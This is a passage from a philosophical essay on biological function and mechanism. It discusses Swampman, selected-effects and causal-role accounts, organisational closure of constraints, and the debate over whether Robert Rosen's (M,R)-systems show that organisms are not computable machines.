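The causal-role account has more difficulty here than it had with heart sounds. Cummins's standards for an interesting analysis exclude heart sounds because they are too simple, but they don't exclude the growth of an overgrown scar, which involves complicated interactions among many kinds of cells and signals. A pathologist could correctly say that certain cells have the function of supplying collagen for that growth, but nothing in the analysis marks the growth as a disorder.

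### A duplicate with no ancestors

In 1987, Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp, reducing Davidson's own body to its elements and, by coincidence, turning the tree into his exact physical double. Philosophers call the double Swampman. If Swampman cut his finger, his blood would clot and new skin would cover the gap, just as would have happened to Davidson.

On the causal-role account, Swampman's finger heals, because his blood and skin can do everything that Davidson's could. The same seems true if a part's function is how it helps the organism maintain itself, an approach that Corti (2022) describes in *The 'Is' and the 'Ought' of the Animal Organism*. But on the selected-effects account, Swampman's blood is not supposed to clot, because he has no ancestors. His finger changes exactly as a healing finger does, but it has no function to recover.

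Millikan accepts this. In *On Swampkinds*, she writes that Swampman's organs work neither properly nor improperly, except relative to an observer's interests. If his brain would make good soup for a cannibal, then making soup is as much its function as thinking is.

She defends the result by comparing her definition to the discovery that water is H₂O. The definition is meant to identify what purposes are, not to match everything people would say about imaginary cases. In the real world, anything as intricate as a heart has the right sort of history, so complexity is a reliable sign of function. But it is only a sign, just as turning litmus paper red is a sign of acidity and not what makes something an acid. Swampman's heart would be like fool's gold, which can fool even people who know what "gold" means.

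The comparison with fool's gold is not entirely convincing. A chemist can tell fool's gold from gold by testing it, whereas a doctor could examine Swampman's heart for years without finding any difference from Davidson's. If an artery became blocked, she would treat it the same way and for the same reasons. Millikan can answer that biologists often classify by history. They count an animal as a dog because it descends from dogs, however closely something else might resemble one. Still, this answer seems more useful to a biologist studying where hearts came from than to a doctor deciding whether this one needs an operation.

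Swampman might soon acquire functions. Garson (2016) defends a broader version of the selected-effects account, in which a thing can acquire a function by outlasting others, even if it doesn't reproduce. If some of the connections between Swampman's nerve cells survived because of what they did, while others disappeared, the surviving connections would acquire functions during his lifetime. His heart would still have no function unless it had gone through a similar selection process.

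### What this means for reduction

If the selected-effects account is right, the present physical facts about an organism do not determine what its parts are for, because two bodies can be physically identical today and have parts with different functions. The argument from function is correct to that extent. On this account, a complete description of every molecule in a cut finger would not be enough to tell whether the finger was healing.

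The present physical state of a body part does not fix its function, but neither does the present state of a painting fix who painted it, and no one finds that mysterious. A part's function also depends on which animals lived, bred and died, and on what their parts were doing at the time. If those events were physical, as reductionists believe, the whole physical history fixes the function. A complete account of healing would then have to include that history, but it would not need a nonphysical ingredient like Driesch's entelechy.

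Given the same blood and the same wound, a clot forms in the same way and at the same speed, whatever the blood's evolutionary history. Past selection explains why people have blood that clots, which a description of clotting leaves out. Because different physical mechanisms can perform the same function (multiple realisation), it would still be hard to *derive* a general account of functions from physics, but that problem is not unique to functions.

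If the causal-role account is right, present physical facts determine what each part contributes to anything the organism can do. A reductionist who accepts this account gives up some of the ordinary meaning of "supposed to", and must say either that the missing part of the meaning corresponds to nothing in the organism or that it comes from somewhere else.

So neither account supports the argument, which requires a standard that really applies to the organism but that physical facts, past and present, do not fix. The selected-effects account offers a real standard but traces it to physical history, and the causal-role account relies on physical facts without offering a standard. Someone who rejects both accounts would have to explain what else makes it true that blood is supposed to clot.

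### Whether functions exist only in our descriptions

One possible answer is that people assign functions to things. John Searle argued in 1995 that we discover what the heart causes, but when we call pumping its function, we add the value that survival is good. If people cared above all about glorifying God with thumping noises, he said, the heart's function would be to thump, and a noisier heart would be a better one.

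Some followers of Kant hold a milder view, according to Cuciniello (2026) in *What teleology (if any) does the Organisational Approach naturalise?* They think biologists can explain organisms completely by mechanisms, but need to think in terms of purposes to see a tree or a bird's eye as more than a heap of matter. On this view, purposes guide research without being among the things it discovers.

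A more sceptical view is that nothing has a function. Bigelow and Pargetter trace this view partly to the assumption that functions would have to be properties that exist now and actively cause things. Defenders of selected effects can reject that assumption because properties that depend on history, such as being someone's sister, can also be real.

If Searle is right, the argument from function does little to undermine mechanism. Botanists cannot tell which plants are weeds by studying plants alone, because a weed is a plant that somebody doesn't want, but no one thinks botany has therefore missed something about plants. On Searle's view, though, a full account of healing would include creatures with interests and values, and a reductionist would have to explain their minds as well.

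Parasites are a difficulty for Searle. A tapeworm has hooks that grip the wall of the gut. Almost everyone who studies tapeworms would like them to let go, but still regards gripping as the hooks' function. Searle could say that these people are judging the hooks by whether they help the tapeworm survive, even though they don't value its survival. But then the function depends on a standard that people adopt only for study, and once they have adopted it, facts about the worm determine the answer. On the selected-effects account, the hooks' function depends on the worm's ancestors, and would be the same if no one had ever studied tapeworms.

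Searle's view is more persuasive about a stronger sense of what ought to happen. Cummins notes that in some species of salmon, the working of the sex organs kills the fish, so performing a function is not always good for the organism. Similarly, evolutionary history might show that an overgrown scar departs from what scars did for our ancestors, but this isn't why anyone wants it treated. A patient goes to the doctor because the scar itches and hurts, and would have the same reason to go if scars had always done so.

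## Organisation and the mutual dependence of an organism's parts

Clotting keeps blood in the body, and the body makes the platelets and proteins that form clots. Some philosophers think this kind of mutual dependence explains what clotting is for, without appeal to ancestors or to what people care about. They also see it as an argument against mechanism. If an organism's parts exist only because of the whole, an explanation that starts with the parts seems to start in the wrong place. This argument goes back to Immanuel Kant's *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790).

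### Kant's natural purposes

In section 64, Kant calls a thing a *natural purpose* if it is "both cause and effect of itself". His example is a tree, which produces other trees of its kind and produces itself by growing. Its parts also keep one another alive, since the tree grows leaves and would die if someone kept stripping them off.

Section 65 turns this into a definition with two requirements. The first is that the parts exist and take their form only because of their relation to the whole. A watch meets this requirement too, because the watchmaker had the whole watch in mind when he shaped each wheel. The second is that the parts produce one another and so make up the whole themselves. A watch does not meet this requirement, because one wheel moves another but does not make it, and a watch cannot replace a wheel that someone has removed.

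Kant thought that mechanism could not account for a natural purpose, such as a tree. As Cuciniello notes, scholars disagree about what Kant meant by "mechanism", but on one common reading it means explaining a whole by its parts. If the parts of a tree also depend on the whole tree, we can't explain the parts without already assuming the whole. In a watch, the watchmaker's idea of the whole explains the parts, but a scientist can't assume that anyone had such an idea of a tree.

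Kant concluded that the idea of purpose can guide the search for mechanisms, but denied that science could show an organism's purposes to be real. Philosophers who now defend the *organisational approach* think he described organisms correctly but was too quick to rule this out. They believe the mutual dependence of an organism's parts is an ordinary physical fact that biologists can study.

### Closure of constraints

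Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, define this circular dependence exactly, starting from a distinction between processes and constraints. A *process* is a change that alters, uses up or produces something, such as the movement of oxygen from the lungs to the tissues. A *constraint* is a structure that channels a process and stays unchanged while the process takes place.

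More formally, suppose A turns into B over a time scale τ. C is a constraint on this process at τ if:

- C makes a difference to B; and
- the features of C that make the difference stay the same throughout the process, at τ.

Blood vessels constrain the movement of oxygen. Without them oxygen would only diffuse, and their shape hardly changes in the time blood takes to circle the body. An enzyme constrains the reaction it speeds up. It changes when it binds to another molecule but returns to its original form by the end of the reaction. Both eventually wear out, so a thing is a constraint only relative to a particular process and time scale.

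Because constraints wear out, something has to replace or repair them. One constraint *depends* on another if the second constrains a process that produces the features the first needs to work. Enzymes, for example, depend on ribosomes, the cell structures that assemble proteins without being used up.

A set of constraints has *closure* if:

- each constraint in the set depends directly on at least one other in the set;
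- at least one other constraint in the set depends on it; and
- the set does not split into two sets that are each closed.

The word "directly" excludes looser partnerships. In a group where some people hunt and others cook, everyone needs both, but the group depends on the hunting only indirectly because the meat is cooked before anyone eats it. Montévil and Mossio think the parts of an organism depend on one another more tightly than this.

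Three constraints can form a ring in which each helps to produce the next. A fourth may help to produce one of the three, though nothing in the ring produces it. The ring may also produce a fifth, which contributes nothing in return. Only the ring is closed, and the other two belong to its surroundings. A dressing on a cut finger is like the fourth constraint, because it protects the new skin but the body did not make it.

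The ring must also include both fast and slow constraints. For example, the body quickly makes an enzyme that constrains the slow hardening of bone. If every constraint were slower than the one that produced it, the ring could never close.

Only the network of dependence among an organism's constraints is closed; the organism itself constantly takes in food and air. This idea of closure adapts Robert Rosen's claim that an organism produces all of its own efficient causes, roughly the things in it that bring about changes without being used up.

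### Blood sugar

Bich, Mossio and Soto (2020), in *Glycemia Regulation*, apply the definition to the control of blood glucose. Textbooks usually describe this as a feedback loop, like a thermostat. When glucose rises after a meal, the pancreas releases the hormone insulin, which makes muscle and fat take up more glucose. When glucose falls, the pancreas releases glucagon, which makes the liver release stored glucose. Bich and colleagues object that this description takes the normal range of glucose as given, treats all the components as links in one chain, and leaves out what keeps the components in existence.

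They start instead with seven processes: eating and digesting, carrying glucose in the blood, taking it into cells, breaking it down for energy, storing it, releasing it from storage, and making it from other substances. Then they identify what constrains each one, such as the gut, the blood vessels, the enzymes and the liver cells. All of these structures depend on the glucose whose movements they constrain. Between meals, for example, the liver supplies glucose to the cells of the blood vessels, and the vessels supply the liver with blood, so neither would last long without the other.

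Insulin and glucagon are *second-order constraints*, because they change how other constraints work. When more glucose enters a beta cell in the pancreas, the cell makes more ATP. The extra ATP closes some channels in the cell's membrane, which changes the voltage across it. Other channels then let in calcium, and the cell releases stored insulin. The body also builds and repairs beta cells, so the regulators are part of the network they regulate.

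Bich and colleagues argue that this picture helps with a puzzle about diabetes. In the simple loop, high blood sugar should reduce the release of glucagon. But people with type 1 diabetes, who have lost most of their beta cells, can have high blood sugar and high glucagon together. Part of the reason is that insulin from beta cells normally restrains the neighbouring cells that release glucagon. The simple loop is therefore incomplete, but someone who preferred feedback loops could add the missing connection without mentioning closure.

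The example also only sketches closure. Showing that all the organs need glucose doesn't establish closure, because cells use glucose up and so it isn't a constraint. To meet the formal definition, Bich and colleagues would have to trace which constraints directly produce which others. Montévil and Mossio admit that nobody has a complete description of this kind for any organism.

### Why a flame and the water cycle fail the test

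Water evaporates from the sea, forms clouds, falls as rain and runs back to the sea. Each stage in this cycle of processes turns into the next, whereas an enzyme survives the reaction it constrains. Montévil and Mossio say that the ground and the sun constrain the cycle, which produces neither. Rivers complicate this a little because they carve the beds that channel them. A defender of closure of constraints has to add that river beds do not form a network in which each maintains others, which is plausible but takes some geology to show.

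Like an organism, a candle flame helps sustain itself. Its heat melts and vaporises the wax that it burns, and the rising hot air draws in fresh oxygen. Physicists call this a *dissipative structure*, a pattern that lasts only while energy and matter flow through it. According to Bich and colleagues, external conditions mostly or fully determine such structures. The flame doesn't make the wick or the wax, and it has no distinct parts that do different jobs and produce one another. In *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009) require this differentiation as well as closure.

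Researchers still disagree about whether a flame constrains itself in some simpler way. Mossio and Bich (2014), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, leave the question open and accept that if some non-living things constrain themselves, purposes exist outside biology.

### Functions without ancestors

On the organisational account, a part's function is what it does to help maintain an organisation that in turn maintains the part. The heart's function is to pump because pumping helps maintain the body, which in turn maintains the heart. The heart also makes a thumping sound, but this is not its function because the sound does not help maintain the body.

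Mossio and colleagues claim that this account combines the strengths of the two older ones. Like the selected-effects account, it explains why the part is there, since a heart that stopped pumping would soon cease to exist. Like the causal-role account, it is based on what the part does now. It also offers a standard that does not depend on anyone's interests, because the organism itself will break down if its parts stop doing certain things. The cells that supply collagen to an overgrown scar help maintain the scar but not the patient, so supplying that collagen is not their function in the patient's body.

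Critics have raised several problems:

- *Malfunction.* Like the causal-role account, this one has trouble with a heart that cannot pump. Defenders reply that the lungs and blood vessels can work only if the heart beats at a suitable rate, and that this sets a standard even for a heart that does not meet it. Corti asks where the standards for regulators come from, since regulators are partly independent of what they regulate.
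- *Reproduction.* The sex organs that kill Cummins's salmon clearly have a function, but it isn't to maintain the salmon. Some defenders answer that the organisation continues across generations, which makes the account more like the selected-effects account it was meant to replace.
- *History.* Artiga and Martínez argued in 2016 that the organisational account is really a historical one. One reason to agree is that a heartbeat cannot explain why the heart exists at that same moment. It can only explain why the heart exists a little later. If so, Swampman's heart would have to beat for a while before it had a function.
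- *Liberality.* Garson objected in 2017 that the account gives functions to too many things. A tumour may be an example. Many tumours release signals that make blood vessels grow into them, and these vessels keep the tumour's cells alive.

Rider, in *Closure of Constraints as a Theoretical Model*, answers the objection that closure is too liberal by treating it as a deliberately simplified model, so an odd case does not refute it as it would refute a definition. This is a reasonable defence of closure as a research tool, but it is less help to someone who wanted closure to settle whether blood is really supposed to clot, because a simplified model can be useful without settling that.

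### Whether a whole can cause itself

Teufel argues that Kant was right to doubt that science could find real natural purposes. According to Teufel's *Wholes that cause their parts* (2009), nobody has worked out how the parts and wholes in such an account are supposed to be related. Cuciniello sets out the argument in detail. Mechanism, as Teufel understands it, defines a whole by its parts, so that a thing with different parts is a different thing. It also allows parts to make up a whole at a given moment but does not allow the whole to cause its parts at that moment. Anyone who wants an organism to be both cause and effect of itself must then meet three requirements:

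- the whole exists before the parts it causes;
- the whole that does the causing is the same whole that results; and
- nothing causes its own cause.

Suppose someone cuts a finger on Monday and has new skin by Friday. If Friday's body is strictly the same thing as Monday's, then the same body both caused the new skin and resulted from it, which breaks the last requirement. If they are different bodies because they have different parts, one body has caused the next. Nothing has caused itself, and the process "walks and quacks like good old mechanism". The remaining option is that the whole that acts is something other than its parts taken together. Teufel thinks this abandons the relation between parts and whole that the account was supposed to explain.

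### Whether the whole controls anything

James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne raise a more practical objection in *Biological agency* (2025). They criticise biologists and philosophers who say that whole organisms control their own development and behaviour, arguing that researchers who look closely usually find that some part is in control. For example, one group of nerve cells in the brain largely controls a mammal's daily rhythm, even though the rhythm looks like something the whole animal does. To test whether the whole animal was in control, an experimenter would have to change the whole without changing any part, which is impossible. Craver's test for the parts of a mechanism had the same problem.

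DiFrisco and Gawne think some causes are not molecular. For example, the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane affects the membrane's channels, and the channels affect the voltage. They count this as a mechanism because researchers can change the voltage and see what follows. By contrast, saying that a wound heals because the organism has the goal of healing does not help anyone predict when healing will fail. They use natural selection to explain why organisms appear to have goals.

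Philip Ball, in *A response to 'Biological agency'*, complains that the paper's target is too broad. But "Biological agency" hardly targets the organisational approach. It says that the claim that a cell's parts depend on one another and together maintain the cell is defensible, and denies only that this makes the cell as a whole responsible for what happens in it.

### Cuciniello's replies and verdict

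Cuciniello agrees with much of this. She replies that the organisational approach never treats the whole as an extra agent that acts on its parts. Saying that the heart depends on the whole body means only that it depends on the lungs, the vessels and other parts, which also depend on it.

She replies that Teufel looks for the whole in the wrong place. A living thing must constantly replace its matter to stay alive, but the relations among its constraints remain the same. A body has different skin cells on Friday than it had on Monday, but its skin, blood and heart still depend on one another in the same way. Defenders of closure also set aside the order of events and consider a period long enough for every constraint to act. Over that period, the heart and lungs maintain each other, and it makes no sense to ask which acted first.

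Teufel could answer that the circle appears only because the description leaves out the dates. *The Nature of Organization in Living Systems* (Márquez-Zacarías, Ortiz-Muñoz and Bingham, 2025) uses two kinds of diagram. A diagram of which kinds of thing can turn into which may contain loops, but a diagram of what actually happens over time cannot, because no individual thing can help to produce itself. Monday's heartbeats help to maintain Tuesday's lungs, which help to maintain Wednesday's heart. The pattern recurs, but it is not obvious that a recurring pattern causes itself.

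Cuciniello seems to have shown that mutual dependence is compatible with mechanism. It is harder to say whether this dependence fits Kant's description, and Teufel might regard her account as the familiar kind of mechanism he had in mind.

Cuciniello's own verdict on the approach is mixed, and she distinguishes two versions of it. In the *minimal* version, an organism maintains a stable organisation, and regulation serves to restore it. After someone loses a kidney, for instance, the other one grows to do the work of both. Cuciniello thinks this version works as a theory of physiology. She thinks it also fits purposes into nature, but only because it recognises a single narrow purpose, that of continuing to exist in the same form.

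In the *regulative* version, regulation can also change the organisation, so the theory can cover development. Cuciniello finds serious problems here. A tadpole maintains itself with gills and a tail, and then dismantles them. Bich and Skillings say that the tadpole's goal at each stage is its current organisation, not the future frog, and that the organism itself regulates its development. Rama, in *Autonomy and Development*, argues instead that organisms have goals beyond self-maintenance. Cuciniello points out that if even the relations among the constraints change, it is unclear what stays the same, and Teufel's problem returns. It is also unclear where the regulators' goals come from. If natural selection supplied them, the organism's purposes may be ordinary adaptations. She concludes that this version is promising but has not yet shown that such purposes belong to nature.

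Healing falls on both sides of her distinction. Closing a cut restores an earlier organisation, as the minimal version requires. But a salamander regrowing a limb, or a rabbit regrowing part of its ear, repairs itself by a process much like development.

### Joining mechanisms to organisms

Bich and Bechtel (2022), in *Organization needs organization*, think that the new mechanists and the defenders of closure have each explained only part of biology. The mechanists explain how parts work together to produce a phenomenon, but say little about what builds the mechanism or sets it going at the right time. The defenders of closure explain why an organism needs its parts, but often so generally that they leave out how any particular part works.

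Bechtel and Bich's *Grounding cognition* (2021) describes a mechanism as a system of constraints that directs free energy, the energy available to do work. A *production mechanism* makes or moves something. A *control mechanism* measures some condition and changes how a production mechanism works.

Bich and Bechtel's main example is how the bacterium *E. coli* digests lactose, the sugar in milk. The bacterium needs three enzymes to do this, but making them is wasteful if there is no lactose or if glucose, a better fuel, is available. One protein responds to a molecule that the cell makes when glucose is absent. Another blocks the genes for the enzymes until it binds to a sugar that signals the presence of lactose. When glucose is absent and lactose is present, the cell starts to make the enzymes. These molecular steps are a mechanism in the usual sense. Bich and Bechtel add that the two proteins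 count as regulators because their responses help to maintain the bacterium that produces them.

Like an organism, a steam engine with a governor has a control mechanism, which adjusts the steam to keep the speed constant. But no part of the engine builds or repairs the engine or its governor. Organisms contain many controllers that depend on one another for construction and repair, and Bich and Bechtel argue that no single controller is in charge of the rest. This fits DiFrisco and Gawne's view that parts do the controlling.

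DiFrisco and Gawne discuss the same bacterium but see no need for a second vocabulary. They describe a switch with two stable states, which natural selection probably favoured because the supply of sugars varies. The two sides agree about the molecules but disagree about whether "this keeps the bacterium alive" explains something that the mechanism and its evolutionary history do not.

### What a list of parts leaves out

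A list of an organism's parts omits its organisation. Márquez-Zacarías and colleagues give the example of a system containing three items of type *a* and two of type *b*. This list doesn't show what will happen next. If an *a* and a *b* can combine to make a *c*, and a *b* and a *c* can combine to make an *a*, the system can become two *a*s, one *b* and one *c*, and then perhaps three *a*s. Under different rules, the same items would change differently. A reductionist can easily accept this, because a mechanism is more than a list of parts.

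Some defenders of closure, such as Mossio, Bich and Moreno (2013) in *Emergence, Closure and Inter-level Causation in Biological Systems*, argue for the stronger conclusion that parts in a certain configuration have causal powers that do not reduce to those of the parts. This is plausible if it means that separate parts lack these powers, since scattered heart cells cannot pump blood. But that is not enough for emergence in Broad's sense, because closure gives no reason to think that the parts follow different rules in an organism than elsewhere.

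An account of a single mechanism, such as clotting, leaves out the living body that supplies its parts, as Nicholson objected. Bich and Bechtel argue that combining such accounts will never produce an account of the organism as a self-maintaining whole, because each starts from a phenomenon that a researcher has picked out. But a researcher could pick out self-maintenance itself. The parts of that mechanism would be all the constraints in the closed network, and its arrangement would include every way they depend on one another. To show that even this description omitted the organisation, defenders of closure would need to find something about the organism that nobody could work out from the description.

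## Robert Rosen's argument that organisms are not machines

The American theoretical biologist Robert Rosen believed he could prove that organisms are not machines. In *Life Itself* (1991), he argued that organisms produce all of their own efficient causes, and that no system a computer can fully model does this. He had been working on the idea since 1958, following his teacher Nicolas Rashevsky, whose motto was "Throw away the physics, keep the organisation".

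Siekmann (2017), in *An applied mathematician's perspective on Rosennean Complexity*, gives an example that makes the motto sound more reasonable. Many types of cell transmit signals through rises and falls in their calcium level. They use much the same channels and pumps, but the pattern differs greatly between cell types, so the difference seems to come from how the parts are connected. Rosen went further, treating the parts as black boxes and describing only what each one makes and from what.

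### Metabolism, repair and replication

Rosen called his model a *metabolism-repair system*, or (M,R)-system. Let A be the materials that a cell takes in and B the products it makes from them. The enzymes that do the converting act like a mathematical function f, which takes A and gives B:

B = f(A)

Enzymes wear out, so Rosen added a function Φ (phi), which uses the products of metabolism to make f again:

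f = Φ(B)

Whatever carries out Φ will wear out too, so a third function, β (beta), makes Φ from f:

Φ = β(f)

Rosen called the work of Φ "repair" and the work of β "replication", but neither word has its usual meaning here. Repair means replacing worn-out components with new ones, which happens all the time in uncut skin. When a wound heals, cells restore the arrangement of a tissue. Rosen's equations don't represent arrangement in space, so a cut could stay open permanently while the cells around it still satisfied them. Piedrafita, Montero and colleagues (2010) point out in *A Simple Self-Maintaining Metabolic System* that he paid almost no attention even to the skin or other barrier around an organism.

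### How the loop closes

Something also has to make β, and something else has to make that, apparently without end. Rosen proposed that b, a product the cell's metabolism already makes, can serve as β. Mathematically, this requires that no two of the repair functions the cell could have make the same f from b. Then b and f together determine Φ, so b can serve as the function that turns f into Φ.

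Simple arithmetic shows how this works. Suppose that every possible metabolism multiplies its input by some number, and that this cell's multiplies by 3, turning 2 into 6. Every possible repair function multiplies the product by a fixed number and uses the answer as the multiplier of a new metabolism. To get 3 back from 6, the fixed number must be one half. Anyone who knows the product and the metabolism can find the repair function by dividing 3 by 6, and in that sense the 6 can serve as β. The condition would fail if the cell could also have a repair function that always made "multiply by 3", whatever it received, because two different repair functions would then fit the same facts.

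Rosen took his vocabulary from Aristotle. One answer to "why does B exist?" is "because of A", its *material cause*, and another is "because of f", its *efficient cause*. Rosen thought that a physicist can answer "why f?" only by saying that f is a law of nature, whereas in an organism f has a cause inside the organism. A system is *closed to efficient causation* if it produces every efficient cause within it. As with the closure of constraints, such a system can still take in food and energy.

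Siekmann objects that the mathematics doesn't show that organisms are closed in this way. Any function that turns f into Φ could serve as β, and a mathematician can always label it with some member of B. This doesn't establish that a real product of metabolism plays that role, so he treats closure as a hypothesis for biologists to test. A looser form of the hypothesis is widely accepted. Cárdenas, Letelier and colleagues (2010), in *Closure to Efficient Causation, Computability and Artificial Life*, say it is uncontroversial that an organism must generate the catalysts it needs. What Rosen inferred from this is disputed.

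### A small chemical example

Juan Carlos Letelier, Athel Cornish-Bowden and their colleagues designed a set of imaginary reactions to make the idea concrete. The surroundings supply three raw materials, S, T and U. There are two catalysts, STU and SU, which take part in reactions without being used up, and three catalysed reactions:

- *Metabolism*: STU picks up an S and then a T, and releases them joined together as ST.
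- *Replacement*: SU picks up an ST and then a U, and releases them as a new STU.
- *Replacement of the other catalyst*: STU picks up an S and then a U, and releases them as a new SU.

STU, SU and ST also decay. In Rosen's terms, STU is f, ST is B and SU is Φ. STU also serves as β, so the model doesn't need a separate molecule for it. The system produces both catalysts itself, so it is closed to efficient causation.

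Piedrafita and colleagues simulated these reactions on a computer, using ordinary equations for how fast molecules react. They started with the raw materials and a little STU. At one rate of decay, 0.135 units of STU were enough for the system to build up all its other molecules and keep their amounts steady. With less, everything decayed to nothing. At a faster rate of decay, the system needed 11.46 units, and above a certain rate no amount was enough. ST and SU could start the system together, but neither could do so alone, because neither reacts with the raw materials.

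Once the system was running steadily, the researchers removed all the STU, including any that was bound to other molecules. The remaining SU and ST made more STU, and the system returned to its earlier state. It also recovered when they raised the amount of ST a hundredfold. This is a little closer to healing than Rosen's equations are, because the system recovers from a sudden loss, though it has no tissue to restore.

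### What Rosen claimed to prove

Rosen called a system a *mechanism* if a computer could run every model of it, finishing each calculation in a finite number of steps. This is a narrower idea than a set of organised parts that produce a phenomenon. A *machine* was a particular kind of mechanism, much like a computer with its hardware and software. Here, "machine" will refer to both. Rosen concluded that no machine is closed to efficient causation. Since organisms are closed to it, he argued, they are not machines, and they have at least some models that no computer can run.

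Even if this is true, it does not make organisms less physical. Rosen did not suggest that they contain anything like an entelechy, and he accepted that each separate process in an organism could be a mechanism. But if he was right, Broad's archangel would need to do more than calculate to deduce an organism's behavior from its parts.

The proof depends on two ways of describing a system. An *analytic* model starts with the whole and lists measurements of it. A *synthetic* model starts with descriptions of the parts and joins them together. For example, two particles on a line each have a position and a momentum, so joining their descriptions gives four numbers for the pair. In outline, the argument goes like this:

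1. Suppose that a system closed to efficient causation is a machine. Then a finite list of states describes it completely.
2. In a machine, analytic and synthetic models are equivalent, so each component has its own separate part of the list.
3. In a closed loop, some component has more than one job. In the version Rosen used for the proof, f turns A into B and also turns B into Φ. Each job needs its own separate states.
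4. Something must produce each of these separated pieces, and its states must be split in the same way, and so on without end.
5. A finite list has no room for this, so the system is not a machine.

### Objections to the proof

In *A Category Theoretical Argument against the Possibility of Artificial Life* (2006), the computer scientists Chu and Ho concluded that Rosen's proof was wrong. They found that Rosen had never said exactly what it means for analytic and synthetic models to be equivalent, so they had to supply a definition. He also did not explain how to get from a list of a system's states to a diagram of what makes what. The proof needs such a method because it claims that no list of states can produce the diagram of a closed system. In *Computational Realizations of Living Systems* (2007), Chu and Ho named the equivalence of the two kinds of model as one of two crucial assumptions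 behind the theorem.

The simulated reactions give a reason to doubt that each job needs its own states. STU has two jobs, making ST and making SU, and the same molecule can do either, depending on whether it meets a T or a U after picking up an S. Splitting STU into two kinds would raise the question of what makes each kind, but the chemistry doesn't require the split.

Mossio, Longo and Stewart (2009), in *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation*, took a more direct approach and wrote Rosen's loop as a program. They used the *λ-calculus* (lambda calculus), a notation in which one expression can be a function, the input to a function or its output. It can compute exactly what an ordinary computer can, given enough time and memory. With B doing the work of β, and "fA" meaning f applied to A, the equations become:

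fA = B
ΦB = f
Bf = Φ

Substituting the first and third into the second leaves a single equation:

f = ((fA)f)(fA)

Here f is defined in terms of itself. Programmers often define functions this way, and the λ-calculus has a standard expression, Y, for solving such equations, so the definition need not bring back the endless regress. For any function M, applying M to YM gives YM. If G is the function that turns any x into ((xA)x)(xA), then f = YG is a solution, and B and Φ follow from it. The result is a program that outputs a second program, which outputs a third, which outputs the first. Mossio and colleagues also solved the version of the loop that Rosen used in his proof.

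Y solves every equation of this form, whatever the equation describes, so the solution reveals very little about life. But it shows that circularity alone does not make something uncomputable.

### Replies from Rosen's defenders

Chu and Ho (2007) report in *The Localization Hypothesis and Machines* that Aloisius Louie, a former student of Rosen, declared their argument "null and void". Louie also pointed out that Rosen had never called artificial life impossible, only said that life is not computable. That corrects a possible misreading, since someone might build an organism from chemicals even if life is not computable, but it doesn't repair Rosen's proof.

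Other defenders, including Anthony Chemero and Michael Turvey, argued that closed loops are *impredicative* and therefore not computable. An impredicative definition identifies something by referring to a collection that includes it, as "the tallest person in the room" does. Mossio and colleagues reply that Rosen's functions are defined in terms of one another, which is circular but not impredicative. They add that impredicative systems can still be computable, and that one of them, System F, has served as a basis for programming languages.

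A better defence uses Rosen's distinction between a model and a simulation. A simulation only has to give the right results, while a model, in his sense, must have causes that match those in the thing it represents. Siekmann illustrates the difference with two papers by Alan Turing. A computer passes Turing's test for thinking machines if its conversation seems human, however it produces the words. The other paper is meant to explain how patterns arise in an embryo, by describing how two spreading chemicals could form them.

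In a Turing machine, the idealised computer that defines what is computable, the only efficient cause is the head that reads and writes symbols. Nobody has built a computer whose operation produces its own reading head, so Mossio and colleagues concede that no computer can model closure in Rosen's sense, and claim only that a computer can simulate it.

This preserves Rosen's conclusion but makes it much weaker. A computer that simulates a heart has no valves and pumps no blood, but no one infers from this that hearts can't be explained mechanistically. Reduction depends on whether someone could work out what the organism will do from its parts and their interactions, and a simulation can be enough for that.

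Rosen's defenders can still say that the simulations so far are too simple. According to *Rosen's (M,R) system in process algebra*, which describes another computer version, Rosen meant B to represent a whole metabolism and f a whole set of enzymes, but the computer version treats each as a single thing. The simulations therefore don't show that everything a real cell does can be computed, but Rosen's theorem was supposed to rule out simulating even the smallest closed system.

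### The argument in 2026

Rubin, Roli and colleagues (2026), in *Genealogies of organizational closure*, answer some of these critics and call the attempts to disprove Rosen "inconclusive". They say that the λ-calculus version succeeds only because it lets a computation run for ever, while Rosen required computations to finish. If computations must finish, they argue, checking that a loop closes runs into the *halting problem*, Turing's result that no single program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

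But the halting problem doesn't rule out proving that a particular program finishes. The arithmetic example above satisfies all three of Rosen's equations and his condition on repair functions, and each step is a single multiplication or division. The example is nothing like an organism, but Rosen's theorem was about closure, and the closure here is easy to compute. The fact that a living process keeps going doesn't make it uncomputable either. Astronomers can calculate where the planets will be next year, even though the planets keep orbiting the sun.

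Rubin and colleagues also object that the λ-calculus equations misrepresent Rosen's scheme. This objection is fairer, because the λ-calculus lets anything act on anything, while Rosen's condition limits which functions are possible. They call their conclusions provisional and accept that computers can simulate some aspects of living things.

The same paper gives protein folding as a real example of closure. It argues that cells need folded enzymes and that enzymes cannot fold outside the organisation of a cell. The second claim is too strong. Around 1960, Christian Anfinsen and his colleagues unfolded the enzyme ribonuclease in a test tube and found that it could refold and work with no cell present. The paper also points out that AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein shapes, does not match laboratory results perfectly, but this doesn't show that perfect prediction is impossible.

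Bishop and Nasuto (2026), in *From Maps to Metabolism*, treat the theorem as settled and use it in an argument about consciousness. They rely on Louie's later and more rigorous version, in which a system either has a complete loop or has none, and conclude that adding more mechanical parts can never produce one. This does not follow, because adding the last part can complete a loop. People who join hands one by one form a line until the last two take hold and make it a ring. Similarly, Piedrafita and colleagues found that removing any reaction except a decay step from their simulated system left it unable to maintain itself, although every version ran on a computer.

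Part of the disagreement is over the word "mechanism", which Bishop and Nasuto define as something whose organisation comes from outside, from a designer or a context. Organisms are not mechanisms in that sense, and Kant made much the same point when he compared them with watches. But that difference doesn't show that organisms are more than organised parts.

Guénin--Carlut (2026), in *A Tale of Two Principles*, draws on Rosen's earlier work on measurement to argue that no single model of an organism's dynamics can be complete. Any model leaves things out, and these may start to matter when the system interacts with its surroundings. The paper's example is a pendulum whose string slowly frays until the usual law of its motion no longer holds. This is a sensible warning to modelers, but it applies to pendulums too, so it cannot be what separates organisms from machines.

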